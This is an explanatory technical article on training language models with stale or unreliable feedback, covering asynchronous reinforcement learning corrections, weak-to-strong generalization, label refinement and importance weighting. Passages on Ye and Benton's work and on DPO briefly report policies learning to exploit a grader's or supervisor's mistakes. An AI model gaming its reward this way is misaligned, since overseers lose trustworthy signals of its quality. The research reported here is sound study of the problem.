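Every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. Song and colleagues explain this by showing that, under certain conditions, the bias from staleness is at most proportional to the product. The bias disappears at each synchronisation, but its effect on the policy can accumulate if successive cycles push the policy in the same direction.

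Among the runs that collapsed, the synchronisation interval did not affect when collapse was recorded. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is likely because the optimiser's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so an unstable policy's parameters move about the same distance before it fails. The match is exact partly because collapse was recorded at the first synchronisation where it was visible. With an interval of 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun much earlier.

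This result makes short tests unreliable. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 320 with all three random seeds, so a developer who stopped after 250 updates would have missed it. At a learning rate a fifth lower, 8 × 10⁻⁸, the model ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Most other settings had one run each. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also lasted longer at lower learning rates, but it took twice as many updates to collapse as the Llama models at each rate.

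### Limits that depend on uncertainty

In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit on token ratios should depend on entropy rather than being fixed, because ratios naturally vary more where several tokens are plausible. A fixed limit that suits predictable tokens discards useful exploration elsewhere, while a looser one admits noise at the predictable tokens.

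The noise comes from very small probabilities. If the program that writes answers gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.002, the ratio is 2, although the probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. At a probability of 0.5, the same difference moves the ratio only 0.2% away from 1. When the policy gives nearly all the probability to one token but samples another, a tiny disagreement between the two programs can produce an extreme weight.

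Their method, the entropy-normalised trust region (ENTR), keeps a token only if:

(log ratio)² / (entropy + ε) ≤ τ

τ sets the overall strictness, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entropy is well above ε, a token with four times the entropy can have about twice the log ratio and still pass. ENTR drops the tokens that fail and applies GRPO's usual clipping to the rest.

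On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, synchronous GRPO scored 38.6% and asynchronous GRPO scored 28.9%. M2PO raised the asynchronous score to 33.7%, and ENTR raised it to 37.3%. Zhao and colleagues report stable training with samples 30 policy versions old, and steps 2.6 times faster than in synchronous training. They write in their abstract that ENTR matches synchronous GRPO, but it scored slightly lower on this test. Faster steps also don't necessarily mean that training reaches a given accuracy 2.6 times sooner.

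### Choosing which answers to admit

A system can also prevent some staleness instead of reweighting stale samples. Li, Ling and colleagues distinguish staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. The second kind is easier to avoid. If the trainer uses 500 answers per update and 1,500 are waiting, each answer waits about three updates. A queue of 1,000 reduces the wait to about two updates without leaving the trainer short of data.

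Their admission rule, PACE, rejects more answers as the queue grows:

share rejected = (answers waiting − target) / answers waiting

With 1,500 samples waiting and a target of 1,000, the program would reject a third. It smooths this share over time so that a brief surge doesn't cause a sudden loss of data.

Rejecting the oldest answers would favour short answers, and therefore easier problems, because long answers have more time to become stale while they are being written. PACE partly avoids this bias by checking whether age matters. When new parameters arrive partway through an answer, it measures how much the new version's probabilities for the text already written differ from the recorded ones. It then scores the answer for rejection by adding the time spent waiting to a fraction of the average age accumulated during writing. The fraction is close to zero if the policy has changed little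 on that text compared with other recent answers, and close to one if it has changed a lot.

On six maths tests, PACE improved average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Rejecting answers wastes the computing time used to generate them, so the rule makes sense when the generators produce more answers than the trainer can use, but not when answers are scarce.

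### How much of the instability comes from staleness

The program that writes answers and the program that trains the policy can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use identical parameters, because they calculate and round numbers differently. The importance ratio then contains an error that has nothing to do with age. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects:

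log ratio = change since the old version + disagreement between the programs

Suppose the program that generated a sample gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.24, and the training program gives that token 0.25 with the old parameters and 0.30 with the current ones. The full ratio, 0.30/0.24 = 1.25, is the product of two factors: 0.30/0.25 = 1.20 from the change in the policy, and 0.25/0.24 ≈ 1.04 from the disagreement between the programs. The disagreement stays about constant during training, but the change in the policy grows with each update until the next synchronisation, and any bias this change causes in one update affects the next.

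To test each source alone, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps. In one condition, the writer stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers but received every update. In the other, it used ordinary precision but kept the original parameters throughout. Accuracy on arithmetic puzzles was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with a fresh, ordinary writer. With the altered writers it was:

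| Correction | 8-bit writer | Stale writer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated ratios and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring subtracts the average gradient that the writer's token probabilities would produce at each point in the answer. This removes most of the damage from a constant disagreement but much less of the damage from staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan's own method also sends the writer new parameters when the effective sample size falls below half. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. The models and runs were small, but the experiment shows that staleness alone can ruin training.

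Other experiments mix the two sources. In Huang and colleagues' test with tools, fresh samples had an effective sample size of only 55% of the batch, so disagreement between the programs may have caused much of the loss that appears to come from staleness. To make their school-maths tests harder, they also ran them on older graphics cards known to worsen the disagreement. M2PO collapsed in those tests with samples no more than 12 updates old, although Zheng and colleagues had found it stable with samples 256 updates old. The hardware could explain some of this difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that the mix of sample ages also contributed, because their batches contained samples of different ages while those of Zheng and colleagues had nearly uniform ages.

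Mistakes in the test set-up can also look like effects of staleness. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) compared truncated token ratios with SAN, a method that does not use the probabilities from the model version that generated the samples. SAN initially seemed far better. In one set-up, truncation ended with a reward of almost zero in all four runs, but the program had trained on the same batch for the first 33 updates. When each update used a new batch of the same age, truncation reached 67% to 68% accuracy, still below SAN's 75% to 77%. The collapse had come from repeating the batch, not from the age of the samples.

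In Pan's other set-up, the clipping baseline compared the current policy with itself, so every ratio was exactly 1 and nothing was ever clipped. With 96 updates between synchronisations, its accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30%. Under the same conditions, truncation based on the probabilities recorded when the samples were generated ended at 76% to 79%. Staleness contributed to the collapse, but a working correction prevented it for the 100 updates that Pan tested.

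Pan's results also suggest that Song and colleagues' boundary does not apply to every set-up. Pan used 64 updates between synchronisations and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The product of these two numbers is 40 times the lowest value at which the Llama models collapsed, but uncorrected GRPO still ended at 74% to 78% after 100 updates. The model, data and penalty settings differed between the two studies, so a developer needs to find the boundary for each set-up. Recording the ratios and checking which batch each update uses would also help to distinguish stale data from a faulty program.

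### A correct ratio on a wrong reward

The importance ratio corrects for the difference between the policy version that generated an answer and the current one, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. In the earlier problem, the answer key wrongly says 12 instead of 15. If an old version answered 12 in 10% of attempts and the current policy does so in 30%, the ratio is 3, so the correction triples the influence of a false reward.

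This ratio is correct because fresh samples would contain three times as many 12s, each earning the same false reward. Even a perfect correction for staleness can therefore do no better than training on fresh answers scored by the same faulty verifier. Truncating the ratio at 2 would reduce the damage in this case, but it would also reduce the weight of a correct answer that had become three times as likely.

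If the developer later corrects the key, the stored answers need new rewards and new advantages. Their ratios stay the same, because correcting the key does not change how likely either version of the policy was to write them.

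## Replacing weak feedback with the model's own judgement

Discounting a wrong label reduces its influence but doesn't supply the right answer. A model that is more capable than its supervisor may be able to produce that answer, so a developer can replace some of the labels with the model's predictions. The case for this can get stronger during a run, because the model improves while the labels stay the same.

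On yes-or-no questions, replacing the supervisor's labels with the model's answers makes the labels more accurate if the model is right in most of their disagreements. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so this happens only when the model is more accurate overall. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the model is right on 80%, and they disagree on 30%. Then the model alone is right on 20% of questions, and the supervisor alone is right on 10%. Replacing every label raises accuracy by ten points, but it also replaces correct labels with wrong ones on 10% of questions. If those questions share a subject, the model gets worse feedback on that subject.

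### How a model can outperform its supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with models in place of people. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels showed what the student could have achieved. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

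share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and are now several generations old, but later work still uses the design. On 22 sets of language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. Students trained as reward models on ChatGPT comparisons usually recovered only about 10%.

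Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because a pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the weak labels only need to bring out that ability. But the student also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, but the pattern suggests reducing the influence of weak labels as training proceeds.

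The student learns more of the supervisor's mistakes when it can predict them. In a simplified test, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features taken from a language model. The student hardly improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, but it did substantially better when the same number of mistakes were random.

### The confidence loss

To make the student less likely to copy mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards confidence in its own predictions:

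loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, hardened prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the prediction matches the target. The hardened prediction is the student's own prediction turned into a yes or no. The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the weak labels end up with a quarter or half of their original weight. This discount depends on training progress, not on when the supervisor produced the label.

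The two terms are equivalent to one cross-entropy loss whose target mixes the weak label with the hardened prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20%, while the student gives it 60%, which hardens to 100%:

| α | Mixed target for "yes" | Effect on the student's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Falls |
| 0.25 | 40% | Falls |
| 0.5 | 60% | Stays the same |
| 0.75 | 80% | Rises |

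For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. From then on, the target favours the student's answer no matter how certain the supervisor is.

The program sets the threshold for hardening so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer and prevents the student from answering "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings. The loss is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to tasks such as writing an essay.

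With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss. It also had little effect or hurt performance on some datasets, such as those where larger models performed worse even with correct labels.

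Other methods worked better on the remaining tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a somewhat larger one. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the compared answers, without the preferences. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. None of their methods worked consistently in all three settings.

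### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a research organisation that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model outperformed its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was almost perfect, so those datasets could not show any difference.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. However, EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference, and they gave probabilities of 8% and 13.5%. The confidence loss must therefore have done worse on the other five tasks by more than it gained on many of the 16. A developer who used it on a new task could expect a small gain at best, with some risk of a larger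 drop in performance. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this scale, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains they reported for much bigger student models.

EleutherAI tried several other ways of relying more on the student:

- relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels, twice over
- training only on examples about which the student was unsure
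- penalising uncertainty without hardening the predictions
- fitting a simple classifier to the student's internal activations, then using it to relabel the data or to remove the 10% of labels it most strongly contradicted

None of these methods consistently improved the results, and those based on simple classifiers often did much worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, so the student's own predictions would add little.

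### Replacing poor demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to replace than yes-or-no labels because the model has to write an alternative. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, let the supervisor decide between the two versions. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into halves and train one model on each half.
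2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace up to 15% of the demonstrations, starting with those where the supervisor most confidently prefers the new answer, and retrain from the base model.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes from its own training data. Retraining from the base model also prevents mistakes learned in one round from carrying over to the next through the model's parameters.

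Ye and colleagues tested the method with small models supplying both the demonstrations and the comparisons. On school maths problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model's accuracy was:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
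| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also beat DPO in tests with a larger model of 70 billion parameters, with database queries, and with a mix of general instructions and unsafe requests. Robust DPO probably did badly because it assumes errors are random, whereas a small model's mistakes follow patterns.

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting demands on β, which controls how close the policy must stay to its starting point. With unreliable comparisons, a low β lets the policy exploit the supervisor's mistakes. A high β prevents this, but it also prevents the large changes needed to undo what the model learned from bad demonstrations. When the comparisons were always correct, DPO worked well with a low β.

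Replacement can improve the data even if the supervisor often chooses badly. Suppose a demonstration is right with probability a and a new answer is right with probability b, independently. When only one of them is right, the supervisor picks it with probability q. If the supervisor's choice always stands, the accuracy of the data changes by:

(1 − a) × b × q − a × (1 − b) × (1 − q)

A supervisor who is good enough to improve poor data by choosing between demonstrations and new answers may make good data worse. Here q is the chance that the supervisor picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. If the demonstrations and new answers are equally accurate, any q above 50% improves the data. If the demonstrations are right 80% of the time and the new answers 60%, with independent errors, q must exceed 73%.

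For comparison, Ye and colleagues also replaced the same share of demonstrations without asking the supervisor, and the models got worse in all four settings. They suggest that training on unselected model outputs may gradually reduce quality. A model's own mistakes may also be easier for its successor to learn than the mistakes they replace.

In a test with people, workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to make each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. One worker had described a "random forest" as an unmapped natural forest, and another worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. The short time limits made the demonstrations poor, but the comparisons seem to have remained fairly reliable. The test is therefore weaker evidence about tasks where people can't recognise a better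 answer.

### Replacing wrong answer keys

In RLVR, the majority of the policy's answers to a question can serve as a replacement key. The online label refinement of Yang and colleagues begins with several passes through the data using the original keys, and five passes usually worked best. After that, the majority answer replaces a key if it meets two conditions:

- The share of attempts that give the majority answer has risen by more than 5 percentage points per pass, on a straight line fitted to its history.
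- The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.

If the majority's share over five passes is 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 75%, the fitted line rises by 8.5 points per pass, which meets the first condition. The program rechecks both conditions on every pass and returns to the original key if either fails.

In the experiments with inactive and active errors (wrong keys whose answers the policy never gives or does give), average maths accuracy was as follows, with the change from ordinary GRPO in brackets:

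| Wrong keys | Inactive, with refinement | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.9% (+0.4) | 44.0% (+5.8) |
| 30% | 44.4% (+5.7) | 38.7% (+1.7) |
| 50% | 44.9% (+8.8) | 41.9% (+6.4) |
| 70% | 38.9% (+2.1) | 37.2% (+2.2) |
| 90% | 37.4% (+1.2) | 25.1% (+3.4) |

Refinement helped in every condition, but the gains don't follow a clear pattern, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. With active errors in 90% of the keys, refinement only brought the model back to about where it had started (24.8%). With 4,000 problems instead of 800 and half the keys wrong, the gains were 3.6 points for active errors and 5.6 for inactive ones.

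When half the answer keys were wrong and active, the majority answer was right on more than 90% of the problems that met both conditions for replacing the key, but on fewer than 70% of the rest. Dropping either condition lowered the accuracy of the replacements by about 20%.

### How a model can entrench its own mistakes

A model that is confident in a mistake discounts the feedback that would correct it. Suppose a student gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%, while the supervisor gives it 20%. Ordinary training would move the student towards 20%. With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the mixed target is 80%, so the student becomes slightly less certain but keeps the wrong answer. The loss works the same way when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong.

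A majority vote can make a mistake steadily worse. Take the problem whose correct answer is 15, and suppose the policy answers 15 in 40% of attempts and 12 in the rest. Assume that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, and that the policy makes enough attempts for the more likely answer to win the vote. The share of attempts that give 15 then changes as follows:

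| Rewarded answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 40% | 31% | 23% | 16% | 12% |
| Correct key | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

After two rounds with the correct key, 15 is the majority answer, and switching to the majority vote would do no harm. Before that, adding votes makes 15 less likely to win. It wins a majority 27% of the time with nine attempts but only about 12% with 33.

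Now suppose the key wrongly lists 12. This error divides the odds of 15 by 1.5 each round, but training on correctly labelled problems also gives the policy methods that apply to this one. If those methods double the odds of 15 each round, the share of 15 reaches 54% after two rounds, and a vote would correct the key. If they raise the odds by only 20% each round, the share falls to 30% and the vote would confirm the mistake.

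Yang and colleagues give conditions under which the correct answer pulls ahead of a wrong key early in training. It must start out more likely than the wrong answer in the key, and learning from correctly labelled problems must carry over to the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong keys must also stay below:

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much of the learning carries over. If the advantages are equal and half the learning carries over, the limit is one-third. A developer cannot easily measure γ without knowing which keys are wrong, so the formula is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

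Requiring an answer's share to rise before it replaces the key gives some protection. If the policy already gives the same wrong answer in 95% of attempts, that answer's share can hardly rise, so the original key stays in place. For the same reason, a wrong key stays uncorrected when the policy was already giving the right answer almost every time. The rule can also fail if many wrong keys reward the same faulty method, because the resulting answers can become steadily more common on correctly labelled problems too, and then replace their keys.

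Yang and colleagues also trained the model without answer keys, rewarding it for giving its own majority answer. It averaged 36.9% on the maths benchmarks, slightly better than when it was trained with half the keys wrong and active (35.5%). On the three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning, it scored 57.7%, compared with 53.9% for refinement under the same active errors. The model's majority answers were evidently right often enough to be useful.

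Three methods that rewarded only certainty or low entropy did far worse, scoring between 17.3% and 20.6% on the maths benchmarks, below the untrained model. One likely reason is that a policy can become more certain without becoming more accurate, whereas winning a vote at least requires separate attempts to reach the same answer.

Repeated relabelling has a similar weakness. EleutherAI expects that, after many rounds, the student might converge on the most prominent pattern in its own representations, whether or not that pattern is the intended task. The student would still agree with its own labels, so that agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. EleutherAI therefore recommends a validation set with more reliable labels than the ordinary supervisor's. This set would also show the subjects on which the supervisor is still more accurate than the student.

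### Paying for better labels

Expert labels reduce the need to rely on either a weak supervisor or the model, but they cost more. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels with a random error rate of 30% and 1,000 with a rate of 10%, while an expert makes mistakes on 5%. If preferences are nearly even, so that each label again counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, the whole set is worth:

| Treatment of the 1,000 weaker labels | Equivalent number of clean labels |
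|---|---|
| Drop them | 640 |
| Keep them at full weight | 720 |
| Keep them at half weight (the best weight) | 800 |
| Have an expert redo 100 and keep the rest, with the best weights | 865 |
| Have an expert redo all 1,000, with the best weights | 1,450 |

Discounting adds the equivalent of 80 clean labels with almost no extra work. To gain as much from relabelling, the expert would have to redo about 123 labels, which would take about 20 hours at ten minutes each. Discounting is a good first step, but relabelling can add far more. An expert could also correct systematic errors that both groups share, which discounting cannot do.

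The worse the labels are, the more a developer gains from being selective. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. In Ye and colleagues' maths test, DPO scored 36% after one round with the most confident 15% of the small model's comparisons, and 32% with all of them. The excluded comparisons probably contained little information, because the small model was less sure of them.

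Weak labels can remain useful even when correct ones are available. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to a student model's internal activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. The average rose to 78% when the student had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. A developer might therefore train a model on weak labels first, then use experts' time to correct what it has learned.

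Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert feedback a model needs when it mostly grades its own work. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI alignment research. A grader based on the same model as the policy supplied the rewards, while a stronger Claude model played the expert and occasionally gave written feedback and scores. They compared the results with training on the expert's scores alone, which took on the order of 100,000 samples:

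| Grader | Stories: share of gain recovered | Experiment plans: share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, without expert corrections | 8% | 39% |
| Same model, with grading instructions based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Same model, fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

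Without expert corrections, the grader's scores kept rising after the expert's had started to fall. The first row also overstates how well self-grading works, because Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to decide when to stop. Written instructions improved the stories but did no better than plain self-grading on the experiment plans. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the grader learned from the expert's full reasoning instead of only the scores.

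The expert was a language model, so the savings may differ with human experts. The experiments still suggest that the timing of expert feedback matters. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse the damage once the policy had learned to exploit the grader. In the tests with written instructions, they spent most of their expert samples on choosing graders and checking for this damage. Choosing the samples on which the grader was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, did not produce better instructions than choosing at random.

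## Why a smaller weight may not remove an influence

Feedback with a low weight may still have a large effect on the finished model. If training continues long enough for the model to fit every label, the weights may gradually stop mattering. And if the feedback has already changed the model, lowering its weight afterwards doesn't reverse the change. Similarly, Ye and Benton found it difficult to repair a policy once it had learned to exploit its grader.

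### Weights that fade during long training

Statisticians call weighting data unequally "importance weighting". Kimura and Hino (2024) list correcting for wrong labels as one of its applications in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how long the weights keep their effect. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

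The differently weighted networks also largely agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated by comparison, because each weighting was represented by the majority vote of nine runs. Even so, very unequal weights seem to have affected the labels little more than a different random starting point did.

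The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and when they flipped 5% of the labels in each class of the photographs. In the second test they weighted whole classes rather than the flipped labels, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a developer discounts the mistakes.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton left out some of the images of one class, the network still favoured the other class at the end of training, and reweighting the examples did not restore the balance. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, both preserved some of the effect of the example weights, but dropout did not.

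### The margin argument

A weight settles conflicts between examples. If a model can satisfy every example at once, there is eventually no conflict left to settle.

The logistic loss, which DPO also uses, shows how this happens. An example's margin, m, is the score of its recorded label minus the score of the alternative. In DPO, it is the gap between the two implicit rewards. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ once the margin is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives:

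w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m + log(1/w))

For a weight of 0.1, log(1/w) is about 2.3, so the discounted example behaves like a full-weight example with a margin 2.3 points larger, and its influence on training fades a little sooner. If full-weight examples have a margin of 5, a discounted one has the same influence at a margin of about 2.6, roughly half as large. If they have a margin of 100, the discounted one matches them at 97.7. The relative difference is what matters, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which label scores highest, and that difference has shrunk from about half to about 2%.

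As a simple linear classifier trains, the boundary between the classes moves towards the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why weighting the examples doesn't change that position. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and extra copies in the same place don't change where the widest gap is. A weight of zero can change it, because it removes the example.

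Training may need a very large number of steps to get close to this limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the distance from the widest-gap boundary is at most proportional to 1/log t after t steps. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. In a model with one parameter, the margin grows roughly as log(ηt), where η is the learning rate. A margin of 10 takes about 22,000/η steps, and a margin of 100 takes more than 10⁴³/η.

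The simple model doesn't fully explain the cat and dog experiment either. It predicts a margin of about 11 after that run's 625,000 updates, and a weight of 1/256 still shifts that margin by 5.5, so the weights should have had a visible effect. They did not. A flexible network may be able to raise the margins of individual training images without changing its predictions about other images much.

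Before the limit, weights can change how quickly the model learns. Xu, Ye and Ruan found that training approaches the widest-gap boundary faster when examples close to the boundary have more weight. Wrong labels are often hard to fit, so discounting them should make the model memorise them later, which is useful if training ends before then.

Weights learned together with the model may also lose their effect by becoming nearly equal. In a test by Xu, Ye and Ruan, the learned weights differed early on and then moved towards a single constant. The network had five hidden units, so the result only suggests a possible problem for methods that estimate the reliability of labels during training.

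### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly as the margin grows, such as 1/m. The strength of the push from an example is then w/m², so a discounted example and a full-weight one push equally hard when the ratio of their margins is √w. For a weight of 0.1, the ratio is 0.32 however large the margins become:

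| Margin of a full-weight example | Matching margin at weight 0.1, logistic loss | Matching margin at weight 0.1, slower-falling loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 32 |

They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on a set of faces in which some groups were rare. All the networks trained until they classified every training image correctly. Giving the rare groups more weight improved accuracy with the new loss but had little effect with the usual one. With weighting, accuracy under the two losses differed by up to 9 points.

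Early stopping also helped with both losses. Discarding examples from the common groups and training with the ordinary loss was also a strong alternative. But these weights corrected for rarity, not for unreliable labels. A loss that keeps adjusting the model on examples it already fits could also keep adjusting it toward wrong labels, though less so if those labels have low weights.

Label smoothing, as in conservative DPO, stops the margin from growing without limit, but it doesn't necessarily restore the effect of the weights. If the model is flexible enough to reach the smoothed target for every pair, it can minimize each pair's loss regardless of its weight. A penalty on the parameters forces the model to trade off fitting some examples against fitting others, so the weights matter again. But Byrd and Lipton point out that how much they matter then depends on the strength of the penalty.

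### Short runs and contradictory labels

Fading matters much less in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton found that the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. The predictions began to converge only long after the model had fitted all its training labels. In a run of one to three passes, a preference pair with a weight of 0.1 makes a smaller contribution each time the model sees it. NS-DPO's success with conflicting labels is further evidence that weights matter in short runs.

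Developers who reuse a small dataset many times have more reason to worry that the model will memorise doubtful labels despite their low weight. They can stop training early, or keep a random tenth of the doubtful labels at full weight and remove the rest, instead of giving them all a weight of 0.1. Random removal leaves the doubtful labels' average contribution to the gradient unchanged, and the model can't memorise the removed labels. It could still memorise the ones that remain. Random removal loses little information. With 1,000 good labels and 1,000 doubtful ones, the effective sample size is about 1,100, compared with about 1,200 when all the doubtful labels are kept at the lower weight.

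When labels directly contradict each other, their weights matter however long training lasts. If an old label prefers answer B and a new one prefers answer A to the same prompt, no model can fit both. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If the old label has a tenth of the new one's weight, the loss is lowest when that chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%, for answer A. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove the general result for linear models, that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

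Most preference datasets contain few exact repeats. If two similar prompts have contradictory labels, a large model can eventually memorise a separate answer for each. Collecting a second judgement on the same pair therefore has an extra benefit: if the two judgements disagree, the model can't fit both by memorising.

### Lowering a weight after training

Suppose a developer trains a model on January's feedback and discovers in March that the annotators had misread the guidelines. If the developer keeps training the March model with a weight of 0.1 on January's labels, the original effect remains and the labels reinforce the mistake further, though less strongly than before. Only the newer feedback counteracts it. To replace the original influence with a weaker one, the developer has to return to the model from before January and retrain it with the lower weight.

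A low weight on arrival avoids this problem, but the optimiser can cancel it. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares:

step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

If every gradient is a tenth as large, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink equally and the step stays the same. So if a developer gives a long block of early feedback a weight of 0.1, the discount largely disappears once the averages have adjusted. With a setting that *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* used for a 3.9-billion-parameter model, the average of the squared gradients covers roughly the last 20 steps.

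The discount still works if each batch mixes early and late feedback, because the two kinds then contribute unequally to the same average. If mixing is impossible, lowering the learning rate during the early block reduces the influence of early feedback, as the smaller weight was meant to do.

### How later training wears away earlier feedback

Even without any weights, later training gradually reduces the effect of earlier feedback. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, and a quadratic loss, ½λ(θ − θ*)². Here θ* is the best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as θ moves away from θ*. Each step of gradient descent gives:

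new θ − θ* = (1 − ηλ) × (old θ − θ*)

If two runs are identical except that a piece of bad feedback moved θ by an extra amount in one of them, each later step multiplies the difference between the runs by 1 − ηλ. The difference halves about every 69 steps if ηλ is 0.01, and about every 69,000 steps if it is 0.00001. This is the same kind of exponential decay that NS-DPO applies by date, with 1 − ηλ in place of γ, but the developer did not choose the rate.

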